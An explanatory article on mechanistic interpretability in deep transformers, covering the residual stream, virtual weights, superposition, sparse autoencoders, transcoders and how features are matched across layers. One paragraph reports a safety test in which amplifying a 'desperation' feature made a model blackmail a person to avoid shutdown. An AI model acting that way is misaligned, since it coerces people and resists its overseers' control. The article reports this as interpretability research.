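# Tracing computation across many layers in deep transformers

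## How a transformer passes information through its layers

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers examine a network's weights and internal activity and try to explain a given output as a chain of intermediate steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with behavioural testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs.

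Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other large language model. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next token. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. Tracing a chain of steps through so many layers is much harder than tracing one through two or three, mainly because of how the layers connect.

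### The residual stream

At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*. It has d numbers, where d ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The stream starts as the token's *embedding*, a vector the model learned for that token in training. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Researchers say a layer "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, and "writes to" the stream when it adds the output of another such matrix.

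A layer has two parts, or sublayers. The *attention* sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head copies information from some token positions to others. If x_s is the stream at position s, a head adds this vector to the stream at position t:

Σ_s A_(t,s) · W_O W_V x_s

Here A_(t,s) is the share of attention that position t gives to position s, which changes with the text. The matrices W_V and W_O, which are fixed after training, determine what the head copies and the direction in which it writes the copy.

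The other sublayer, the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. In its simplest form it computes

W_out · ReLU(W_in x + b)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each row of W_in, together with its ReLU, is a neuron. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Now write a_k for what the attention sublayer of layer k adds at a given position, and m_k for what its MLP adds. After L layers the stream is

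h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

which is the embedding h_0 plus the sum of all sublayer outputs. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns h_L into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The equation is exact, though it is easy to read too much into it. The term m_30 stands by itself in the sum, but the MLP in layer 30 computed it from everything that came before, so the terms are not independent of each other.

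Each sublayer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the input to layer 40 contains the output of layer 3 as a separate term. Layers 4 to 39 do not have to pass it on. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. For instance, the output weights of certain neurons point almost opposite to their input weights.

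### Virtual weights

A *virtual weight* measures how strongly one component directly affects another's input. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 writes to the residual stream along an output vector u when it is active, and a neuron in layer 40 reads the stream through an input vector v. The virtual weight between them is the dot product v · u, the sum of the products of their matching entries. With u = (2, 0, 1) and v = (1, 3, −1), the virtual weight is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so each unit of activity in the earlier neuron directly adds one unit to the later neuron's input. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the virtual weight is zero and the earlier neuron has no direct effect on the later one. For whole sublayers, the virtual weights form a matrix, which is the later sublayer's input matrix times the earlier sublayer's output matrix. Virtual weights are computed from the network's parameters but are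 not parameters themselves.

When one component writes at one token position and another reads at a different position, the information must pass through an attention head, and the virtual weight includes as factors that head's W_O W_V and its attention weight between the two positions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) sum all the linear routes between a source and a target, both through heads and directly along the residual stream, to get a single weight for that pair on one prompt.

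Almost every real transformer rescales the stream before each sublayer reads it, a step known as layer normalization. Barez and colleagues explain that most of this step folds into the neighbouring matrices, leaving one scaling factor that depends on the input. A virtual weight is therefore correct up to a factor that varies from token to token.

Some recent models change the sum itself. The models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keep several residual streams side by side and mix them at every layer. If the rows of a matrix X are the streams, the update for a layer F is

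X_new = B X + C F(A X)

where A combines the streams into one input, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B does the mixing. Another scheme, Attention Residuals, replaces the plain sum with a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) sets out. Kimi built its 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 model on it. Unrolling either rule shows that an early output can still reach a late layer directly, multiplied by some mixing weight, so the idea of a virtual weight survives with a correction. The tools do not adapt as easily. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several.

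### Counting the routes

A signal can also travel indirectly, through some sublayers and around others. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, counted these paths in image networks that have the same additive structure. At each of n blocks the signal either goes through the block or skips it, which gives 2^n paths. A transformer with L layers has 2L sublayers and so 2^(2L) paths, or about 7 × 10^10 for 18 layers and about 10^60 for 100. The true count is far higher, because this one treats each attention sublayer as a single block and ignores the choice of head and token position.

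It is fair to ask whether these paths are real. With two blocks, the output is

x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))

If f_2 were linear, the last term would split into f_2(x) + f_2(f_1(x)), and the output would be a sum of four separate contributions, one per path. Attention heads split this way when their attention shares are held fixed, but MLPs do not, because they contain a nonlinearity. *On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025) gives an expansion for the general case. It has n terms that pass through one block and n(n−1)/2 terms that pass through two, with the second block of each pair entering through its derivative. The total number of terms again grows as 2^n, but those beyond the second order involve higher derivatives and are very hard to interpret. The paths also share parameters, so they are not 2^n separate networks.

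The paths also do not all matter equally. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, and in a network of 54 blocks, Veit and colleagues calculated that more than 95% of paths go through between 19 and 35 blocks. During training, most of the gradient in that 110-layer network came from shorter paths, 10 to 34 layers deep. A path's contribution to the gradient during training differs from its influence on a finished model's output, so this result does not settle how many paths a tracer can safely ignore in a language model. It does suggest that far fewer than 10^60 paths matter.

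### Ablation

Researchers usually test whether a component matters by *ablation*. They remove or replace the component's output, run the rest of the network on the altered stream, and measure how much the final output changes. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, while mean ablation uses its average over a dataset, which keeps the inputs to later layers closer to normal.

Veit and colleagues ablated whole blocks, turning x + f(x) into x. Each deletion removes half of the remaining paths. In VGG, an older image network in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the 110-layer residual network, most single deletions made no noticeable difference. Even with 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, which leaves about one path in a thousand, the error rate was only around 0.2. So a small ablation effect is weak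 evidence that a component was idle.

### Features and superposition

Blocks and neurons are easy to ablate, but they make poor units of explanation, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for *features*. A feature is a direction in the network's activity, or a learned unit, that becomes active when the network represents a particular concept or pattern, such as French text. The common working assumption is that the stream is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions,

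h ≈ f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + …

where f_i is the strength of feature i and w_i is its direction. Barez and colleagues list a good many counterexamples and regard the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

A network in *superposition* represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons by letting the features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, discuss the smallest case, two features in one dimension. A network can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so that h = f_1 − f_2. If the two are rarely active together, ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout misses at least half of the variance of each. When both are active, they partly cancel, which is called *interference*. In a larger space, interference means that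 a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it.

It is still a hypothesis that large language models rely on superposition. We would expect superposition to produce neurons that respond to several concepts, but Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can arise in other ways too. Still, there is clear pressure towards superposition in a deep model. Elhage and colleagues consider the middle of a 50-layer transformer, where the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and the layers above contain as many again. All communication between the two halves at a given position has to pass through a single residual stream vector.

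Crowding of this kind also makes virtual weights harder to read. Anthropic's 2026 study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* expanded a one-layer transformer's 2.9 million parameters into roughly 331 million virtual weights, covering all those between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. On the direct path from the token "IN" to the output, the largest virtual weight favours "utions" as the next token. "IN" is never followed by "utions" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse, though other paths normally outweigh it. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 0.01 nats. A large virtual weight thus shows that one component could strongly affect another, but whether it ever does depends on which features are active together on real text.

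### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Finding features in superposition takes a second, trained model. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) takes the activity x at one layer and tries to rebuild it from a few active features:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The *encoder* W_enc determines when each feature is active, and the *decoder* W_dec contains the direction each feature writes. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i, where the first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes feature activity. L0 is the average number of features active on a token.

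An SAE identifies the features present at one layer, but not how they cause the features at the next. Suppose one SAE finds feature P just before an MLP and another finds feature Q just after it, and Q depends on a single neuron that computes ReLU(P + R − 1), where R is a third feature. Raising P from 0 to 1 raises Q by 1 when R is 1 but has no effect when R is 0, so no fixed number describes the effect of P on Q. In a real MLP, a feature is usually spread over many neurons, each with its own threshold. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, argue that this makes a neuron-by-neuron account infeasible. Interventions and gradients can measure the effect of P on one prompt, but the result may not hold for other prompts, and averaging over many prompts doesn't give the effect on any particular one.

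Dunefsky and colleagues turned instead to what is now known as a *per-layer transcoder* (PLT). It has the same equations as an SAE and a different target: it receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, minimizing ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_i, where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction. Its features can then stand in for the MLP. The direct contribution of feature i to the input of feature j in a later layer becomes

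z_i · (d_i · e_j)

where d_i is the decoder vector of the earlier feature and e_j the encoder vector of the later one. The bracket is a virtual weight and is the same on every prompt; only z_i changes. If the two features are at different positions, attention enters as before.

Using transcoders instead of SAEs seems to sacrifice little quality. In tests on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders matched or beat SAEs at preserving the model's predictions for a given L0. The researchers also inspected 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. However, a transcoder only approximates the MLP, and it may compute the right output in a different way. Cross-layer transcoders, a later variant, let one feature contribute to the MLP outputs of many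 layers.

### What depth makes difficult

In a deep network, information persists in the residual stream, so the same concept can appear as a feature in dozens of successive layers, and a method that works layer by layer may count it as a new feature each time. Several layers may also compute one feature jointly, so no single layer contains the whole computation. When parallel routes carry the same information, ablating one may change little even though the model was using it. A transcoder's error at one layer becomes part of the input to every later layer, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that such errors can compound. Deeper models also take more work to trace, because each added layer needs its own trained features and adds possible connections to all earlier layers.

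## Following a feature from one layer to the next

Suppose an SAE for layer 10 has a feature for the word "panic", and a separately trained SAE for layer 11 has one too. To trace a computation, researchers need to know whether layer 11 produced something new or an earlier signal stayed in the residual stream. They can't tell from the two *dictionaries*, the sets of features that the SAEs learned, because each stores its features in an arbitrary order and nothing links feature 4,012 in one to any feature in the other. Researchers have to match the features after training, and the answer depends heavily on what they count as a match.

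### What counts as the same feature

Two features might write in the same direction, be active on the same tokens, or have the same effect on the model's output. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give each criterion an exact form. Let d_j be the decoder vector of feature j, scaled to length 1, and let h_j be the feature's strength on a token. Similarity of direction is the cosine d_j · d_k. Similarity of activations is

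E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²])

where E is the average over a dataset. It is 0 when the two features are never active together and 1 when their strengths are always proportional. For similarity of effect, one removes each feature in turn, records how the output changes, and puts those changes into the same formula in place of h_j and h_k.

These definitions are for two SAEs at the same layer. They also apply to SAEs at neighbouring layers because the layers share a residual stream, but comparing directions then assumes that a concept keeps the same direction from one layer to the next.

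A small example shows how the criteria can conflict. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the model's output is the sum of the two entries. In layer 10, feature P writes along (1, 0) and is active, with strength 1, on the tokens "fear" and "dread". Layer 11 has two candidate matches, Q and R. Q also writes along (1, 0), but is active on "calm" and "rest". R writes along (0, 1), but is active on the same tokens as P.

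| Pair | Direction | Activations | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P and Q | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P and R | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the output depended only on the first entry, removing R would change nothing, and P would have no counterpart with the same effect.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that direction and activations can disagree this completely even when both SAEs reconstruct the stream perfectly. They also show that if everything after the features is linear, with a matrix J that maps the stream to the output, similarity of effect equals similarity of activations times the cosine between J d_j and J d_k. Features that are rarely active together therefore cannot have high similarity of effect, however similar their directions are. In a real model, this rule is only approximate.

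The criteria also differ in how much data and computation they require. Comparing features by cosine requires only the SAE weights, comparing their activations requires millions of tokens, and comparing their effects requires extra runs of the model for every feature. Most studies of whole dictionaries have used cosines or activations.

### Features that are active together

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) used activations to relate features in adjacent layers. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 24,576 SAE features per layer, and compared each feature with every feature in the next layer, about 6 billion pairs. For each pair, they computed the Pearson correlation between the two features' activation strengths. They also computed *sufficiency*, how often the later feature was active when the earlier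 one was, and *necessity*, how often the earlier one was active when the later one was.

The result is a graph in which features are nodes and strong similarities are edges. An experimenter set the threshold for a strong similarity by looking at pairs near a trial value, judging whether their descriptions meant the same thing, and adjusting the value until it settled at a correlation of about 0.95. At that threshold, more than half of the features at each layer had no counterpart in the next layer, and a similar share had none in the previous layer. In the later layers, the figure rose to 80%.

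Some features did persist. One chain of six features, all related to panic or fear, runs from layer 0 to layer 5, and each correlates with the next at 0.96 or more. Correlation alone does not establish whether a single signal stays in the residual stream or each feature amplifies the next.

Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the vanished features were still in the stream but the next SAE had failed to learn them. If so, the part of the stream that the SAE could not reconstruct should contain a vanished feature's direction whenever that feature was active. They saw no sign of this and suggest that the features had split or merged.

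The graph shows examples of such changes but not how often they occur. A layer-2 feature for Estonia is rarely active unless the layer-1 features for Baltic places and Estonian names are both active, which resembles an AND gate. A layer-1 feature for the word "Life" is active when either of two layer-0 features is active, which resembles an OR gate. Other features become more specialized in later layers. For example, a layer-2 feature responds to "evidence" in courtrooms, economics and science, while a related layer-4 feature responds mainly to evidence in court.

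When the researchers ablated a sample of the earlier features, the later features that correlated more strongly with them changed more on average. The link was weak, but redundancy between earlier features may have hidden some real causes.

### Features that point the same way

Balcells and colleagues tried cosine similarity as well and dropped it after unpromising early results. Later methods have relied on it, largely because it needs no data. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treat neighbouring dictionaries as shuffled copies of one another and look for the permutation π that undoes the shuffling. Using decoder vectors alone, it is the π that minimizes

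Σ_i ‖d_i^A − d_π(i)^B‖²

where A and B are the two layers. This is a linear assignment problem, for which fast exact algorithms exist.

Before matching, they multiply each decoder vector by its feature's activation threshold, the input strength below which the feature stays at zero. Stream vectors grow longer with depth, and the thresholds grow with them. Multiplying by the threshold therefore restores differences in scale that unit-length decoder vectors lack, and it improved the matches.

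They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, with 16,384 features per layer from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. A language model compared the written descriptions of matched features. Almost none had the same meaning in the early layers, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. From there on, matches stayed meaningful for about five layers. The researchers also used the matching to skip a layer. They encoded the stream at one layer, reordered the features, and decoded them with the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, this reduced accuracy only slightly.

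Balagansky and colleagues blame the poor results in early layers mainly on uneven sparsity. The SAEs at layers 2, 3 and 4 have average L0s of 141, 59 and 125, and matching improved when they picked SAEs with more similar values. That cannot be the whole explanation, because L0 is already steady, at around 70, from layer 5. They also suggest that features in early layers have several meanings and so get poor descriptions.

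Permutations are limited in a more basic way because they match every feature to exactly one feature in the next layer, even if nothing there resembles it. When a feature splits in two, a permutation can match it to only one of its successors.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, drop the one-to-one rule and work backwards. They take a feature in the stream after a layer and use cosine similarity to find its closest match separately in the stream before that layer, the MLP's output and the attention output. A feature that closely matches only the earlier stream probably passed through unchanged. If it matches the earlier stream and a sublayer, the sublayer probably modified it, and if it matches only a sublayer, it is probably new. Some features match none of the three. Repeating the search layer by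 layer produces a *flow graph* that traces the feature back through earlier layers.

These graphs suggest that the layers of Gemma 2 2B fall into three groups. In layers 0 to 5, many features have no clear origin. Layers 6 to 15 are fairly stable. From layer 16 on, more and more features come directly from the previous layer, and after layer 18 the MLPs introduce fewer new features.

Laptev and colleagues also tested whether the matches were causal by subtracting a feature's matched predecessor from the residual stream and checking whether the feature stopped activating. It stopped far more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed a random pick from the five closest, so cosine similarity does contain causal information. Removing one predecessor had less effect when a feature had several active ones.

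Chaining short matches avoids comparing directions over long distances, where they may change. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that decoder vectors from distant layers are not comparable, because each SAE learned to reconstruct a different distribution of vectors. They instead describe a feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by the strength of the activation. To compare two features from different layers, they take the stream vectors for both sets of tokens at a single layer and compute how far one weighted set of points must move to match the other. This matched features better than comparing decoder vectors did, for both neighbouring and distant layers.

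### How many features carry over

Estimates of feature persistence differ widely. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the same GPT-2 SAEs as Balcells and colleagues in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, but counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.3. Between layers 0 and 1, 86.8% of features had no match, compared with 16.0% between layers 1 and 2. In later layers, 60 to 70% of features persisted from one layer to the next.

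Balcells and colleagues had found that up to 80% of features disappear in those later layers. The model and the dictionaries are the same, so the matching criterion must explain the gap. A correlation of 0.95 requires near-identical behaviour, while a cosine of 0.3 is only about three times the average for random pairs. The two criteria may also give different results between layers 0 and 1. The panic feature keeps a correlation of 0.97 across that step, where most features lose their match in direction, so some concepts may change direction there without changing when they are active.

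In Cho and colleagues' data, features that respond to a single word persist more strongly across layers than features with several meanings. Gemma 2 2B has a similar early break, with 82.8% of features having no match after the first step and 51.9% after the second. At each later layer, fewer than 5% go unmatched.

Not all transformers show such high persistence. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that in models trained on gene activity in single cells, only 2 to 3% of features match one in the adjacent layer.

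### Matches that break without any change in the model

All of these figures reflect both how the model changes between layers and how the SAEs differ from each other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the differences between SAEs alone. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% in SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features were still interpretable.

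Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. SAEs that start from identical weights may learn similar features for that reason alone, and Paulo and Belrose think the results of Balagansky and colleagues probably depend on the shared seed. The same caution applies to the flow graphs and to the persistence of more than 95% in Gemma 2 2B, because both used Gemma Scope SAEs.

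The disagreement between seeds is systematic. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features were active less often, tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and had much less effect on the model's predictions.

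The unstable features did not reappear individually, but as a group they filled much the same region of the stream in every run. One region can have many equally good sets of axes. For example, two sets of four perpendicular axes can span the same four-dimensional space even though no axis in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any axis in the other. With a threshold of 0.7, all four features would appear to have vanished.

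This also gives a baseline for comparing layers. If two SAEs for layer 7 agree on only 75% of their features, then a 75% match between an SAE for layer 7 and one for layer 8 is no evidence that the model changed anything.

Whether a feature has a match also depends on training settings. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares dictionaries of equal size that differ in how many features can be active at once. In dictionaries of 32,768 features, only 50.3% had a match when that limit rose from 64 to 128. In dictionaries of 512 features, 76.0% had a match when it rose from 32 to 128.

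Splitting causes a more systematic error. One SAE may have a single feature for "evidence" while the other divides the same occurrences among several narrower features that all point in the same direction. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the activation similarity between the broad feature and a narrow one is then √s, where s is the narrow feature's share of the broad one's total squared activity. With two equal parts, each scores 0.71, and with four, each scores 0.5, while the cosine of the directions stays at 1. For features that are rarely active, Pearson correlation is nearly the same quantity. To pass a threshold of 0.95, a narrow feature would therefore need about 90% of the broad feature's squared activity. If none has that much, the split looks like one feature disappearing and several new ones appearing, whether the model or the SAE caused it.

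A single match cannot follow a feature that splits into several, but matching the feature to a group partly solves this. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of image data, tests whether ablating a feature's match in a second SAE reproduces the effect of ablating the original. To account for splits, it also scores replacements built from several features.

### One SAE for every layer

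Another way to avoid broken matches is to use one dictionary for all layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the stream vectors from all layers of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each feature then has the same encoder and decoder at every layer, so no matching is necessary. They trained such SAEs on Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The SAEs left about 10% of the variance in the stream unexplained in the Pythia models, compared with 21% in Gemma and 30% in Llama.

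They found that a typical feature might be active at layer 4 on one token and at layer 9 on another, but seldom at both on the same token. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream preserves information. They measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over the layers. Across 10 million tokens, the variance for a single feature averaged 54 to 88% of the variance for all features together. On any one token, it was only about 1 to 10% of the feature's own total.

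A concept can last across many layers even if each multi-layer SAE feature is active at only one. The SAE has a single direction for each feature, so if the model rotates a concept a little at each layer, the SAE has to represent it as a series of different features, each active briefly. Lawson and colleagues name this drift as a major obstacle, and they tried to correct for it with learned linear maps that translate each layer's vectors towards the form they take at the last layer. Features then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern remained. Crosscoders go further and give each feature a separate direction at every layer.

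A successor, RouteSAE, keeps the shared dictionary but encodes only one layer per token. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a small router that takes the sum of the stream vectors from several layers and selects which layer to encode. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active features per token, this produced 22.5% more interpretable features than an ordinary SAE. It found word-level features, such as units of weight, in shallow layers and features for longer constructions, such as "more X than Y", in deeper ones. This design limits its use for tracing, because encoding a single layer per token cannot show whether a feature persisted across layers.

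### Similar features with different effects

Even a perfect match in direction or activations would not show what a feature does. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how often comparing directions finds the features that influence each other. In Pythia-160M, they looked for cases where a feature after layer 7 and a feature written by the layer 8 MLP together predict a feature after layer 8. They then ablated the MLP feature and called the effect strong if the predicted feature changed by at least two standard deviations.

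They found 38,125 strong cases. In 88.0% of them, both earlier features had a cosine below 0.7 with the target, and even a threshold of 0.4 missed 62.1%. A high cosine was still informative, since 70.2% of the cases where the MLP feature closely matched the target had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all candidates. In a more limited check on Gemma 3 4B, which covered only the top-ranked candidates, the 0.7 threshold missed a smaller share, 53.6%.

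These results are evidence against using cosine similarity to find which features cause others, but weaker evidence against using it to test whether two features are the same. If a layer turns one feature into a different one, the new feature should point in a different direction, so the two can have low cosine similarity even though one causes the other.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give a sharper test in a research note from Anthropic, published in *Circuits Updates*. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two similar features active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Both had top examples involving green in computer code, and both directly raised the scores of words for "green". Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. Both features came from a single cross-layer transcoder, so a mismatch between dictionaries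 can't explain the difference.

Their downstream connections explain why. For each feature, the researchers ranked the later features it influences by virtual weight, adjusted for how often the two are active together on real text. Feature A connects to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, the numbers that specify colours in web pages. Feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The researchers therefore predicted that the model would depend on A when asked for the hex value of green. When they inhibited A on that prompt, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

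Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when inhibited. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means the correct feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
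| --- | --- |
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top examples are the usual basis for labelling a feature, but alone they did little better than chance here. Downstream connections helped more than output tokens, but even with all three kinds of information the ranking was far from reliable. The researchers deliberately chose confusing groups, so ordinary features should be easier to tell apart, and ten groups are too few for a precise estimate.

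The same approach helped in a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to do so. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one made the model blackmail the person when the researchers amplified it. That feature connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for talking about it.

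## Features computed jointly by several layers

When similar features appear in several successive layers, those layers may be computing a single feature together, with each layer computing part of it almost in parallel. This is called *cross-layer superposition*. In a 2024 list of project ideas, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that this probably happens but that they would like specific examples.

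### Layers as nearly parallel branches

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, set out the argument for it a few months later. Ignoring attention, two successive MLPs turn the stream h into

h + m_1(h) + m_2(h + m_1(h))

If the first MLP's output did not affect the second, the last term would be m_2(h) and the result would be h + m_1(h) + m_2(h). One wide MLP containing the neurons of both layers would compute the same thing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe the layers as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection through which the earlier layer can influence the later one. In ordinary superposition, a feature is a combination of several neurons in one layer, but the combination can also include neurons in the next layer.

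A model with 60 layers has far more layers than a one-step computation needs. If the inputs to that step are in the residual stream from layer 10 onwards, any later layer can compute part of the result, and Lindsey and colleagues think it may be quite natural for a model to split the computation across several layers.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes *representational* superposition, in which a vector stores more features than it has dimensions, from *computational* superposition, in which neurons jointly compute more features than there are neurons. Cross-layer superposition, as defined here, is computational. Lawson and colleagues use the same term for a few features, active at several layers at once, that together encode one concept. Their definition also includes concepts that one layer computes and later layers only rewrite, while the one used here does not.

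A joint computation can leave misleading partial results in the stream. Take a feature that is active when exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1 and the other is 0. Two neurons can compute it:

ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

If the first neuron is in layer 10 and the second is in layer 11, and both write in a direction that neither reads, their order doesn't affect the final result. But when a and b are both 1, the residual stream contains 2 units of the feature after layer 10, and layer 11 then reduces this to the correct value of 0. An SAE trained between the two layers would therefore find a feature that is strongest when a and b are both 1, although the finished feature should be off in that case.

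### Four ways to build a feature

Suppose feature P is in the stream at strength 1 before layer 10, and feature Q, which points in a perpendicular direction, reaches strength 1 by the end of layer 12. This could happen in at least four ways.

If Q is *carried*, layer 10 reads P and writes all of Q, which then stays in the stream. If Q is *amplified*, layer 10 reads P and writes 0.5 of Q. Layer 11 reads Q at strength 0.5 and adds 0.6 times that, or 0.3. Layer 12 reads Q at strength 0.8 and adds 0.25 times that, or 0.2. A run of layers like this is an *amplification chain*. If the layers compute Q *jointly*, layers 10, 11 and 12 each read P directly and write 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of Q, respectively. In a *multi-step circuit*, layer 10 reads P and writes a different feature, R. Layer 11 then reads R and writes all of Q, and layer 12 adds nothing.

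The cases differ in their *handoffs*, the effects of one layer's output on what a later layer computes. The table compares the results of removing layer 10's output altogether and removing only the handoffs between the three layers.

| Case | Q after layers 10, 11 and 12 | Final Q without layer 10's output | Final Q without handoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carried | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Amplified | 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
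| Joint | 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multi-step | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a separate SAE after each layer, a carried feature appears as three features with the same direction and strength. An amplified feature and a jointly computed one both appear as three features with the same direction and strengths of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so a researcher cannot tell them apart using these SAEs. In the multi-step case, R appears at all three layers because it stays in the residual stream, and Q appears from layer 11. If R and Q are active on the same tokens, a researcher who matches features by their activations could pair R at layer 10 with Q at layer 11 and mistake two steps for one persistent feature.

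Per-layer transcoders do somewhat better, because they predict only what each MLP adds. They would have a single feature for Q in the carried case, and one for R and one for Q in the multi-step case. For either an amplified or a joint feature, they would have three features that write 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of Q. Layer 11 reads Q if the feature is amplified and P if it is joint, but the transcoder's encoder may not show which. If P and Q are always active together in the training data, an encoder that reads P with a weight of 0.3 predicts layer 11's output just as well as one that reads Q with a weight of 0.6, so training does not favor the correct one. Telling the two cases apart then requires an intervention on the model.

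### Testing for a handoff

A quick first check is to compare the direction each layer writes in with Q. If layer 10 writes mostly perpendicular to Q, it is not contributing a share of Q and has probably written an intermediate feature like R, which a later layer turns into Q. This check can't distinguish amplification from joint computation, because every layer writes along Q in both cases.

A perpendicular direction isn't conclusive either, because the direction that represents a feature can change from layer to layer, which is called *feature drift*. Lindsey and colleagues saw substantial drift in most of the features they examined, and they suggest that MLPs move many features to a new direction without otherwise transforming them. Layer 11 could therefore read Q in its old direction and write it in a new one, which would look like a multi-step circuit even though the concept had not changed.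 A researcher would also have to check that the supposed intermediate feature means something different from Q.

A more direct test is to subtract layer 10's output from layer 11's input but leave it in the stream for later layers. Layer 11 then computes m_11(h) instead of m_11(h + m_10(h)). If the model's behaviour is unchanged, layer 11 did not depend on layer 10's result. With more than two layers, each layer's output has to be subtracted from the input of every later layer in the group, as in the last column of the table. In a real model, layer 10 also writes many unrelated features that layer 11 may use, so it is better to subtract only the part that belongs to the feature under study.

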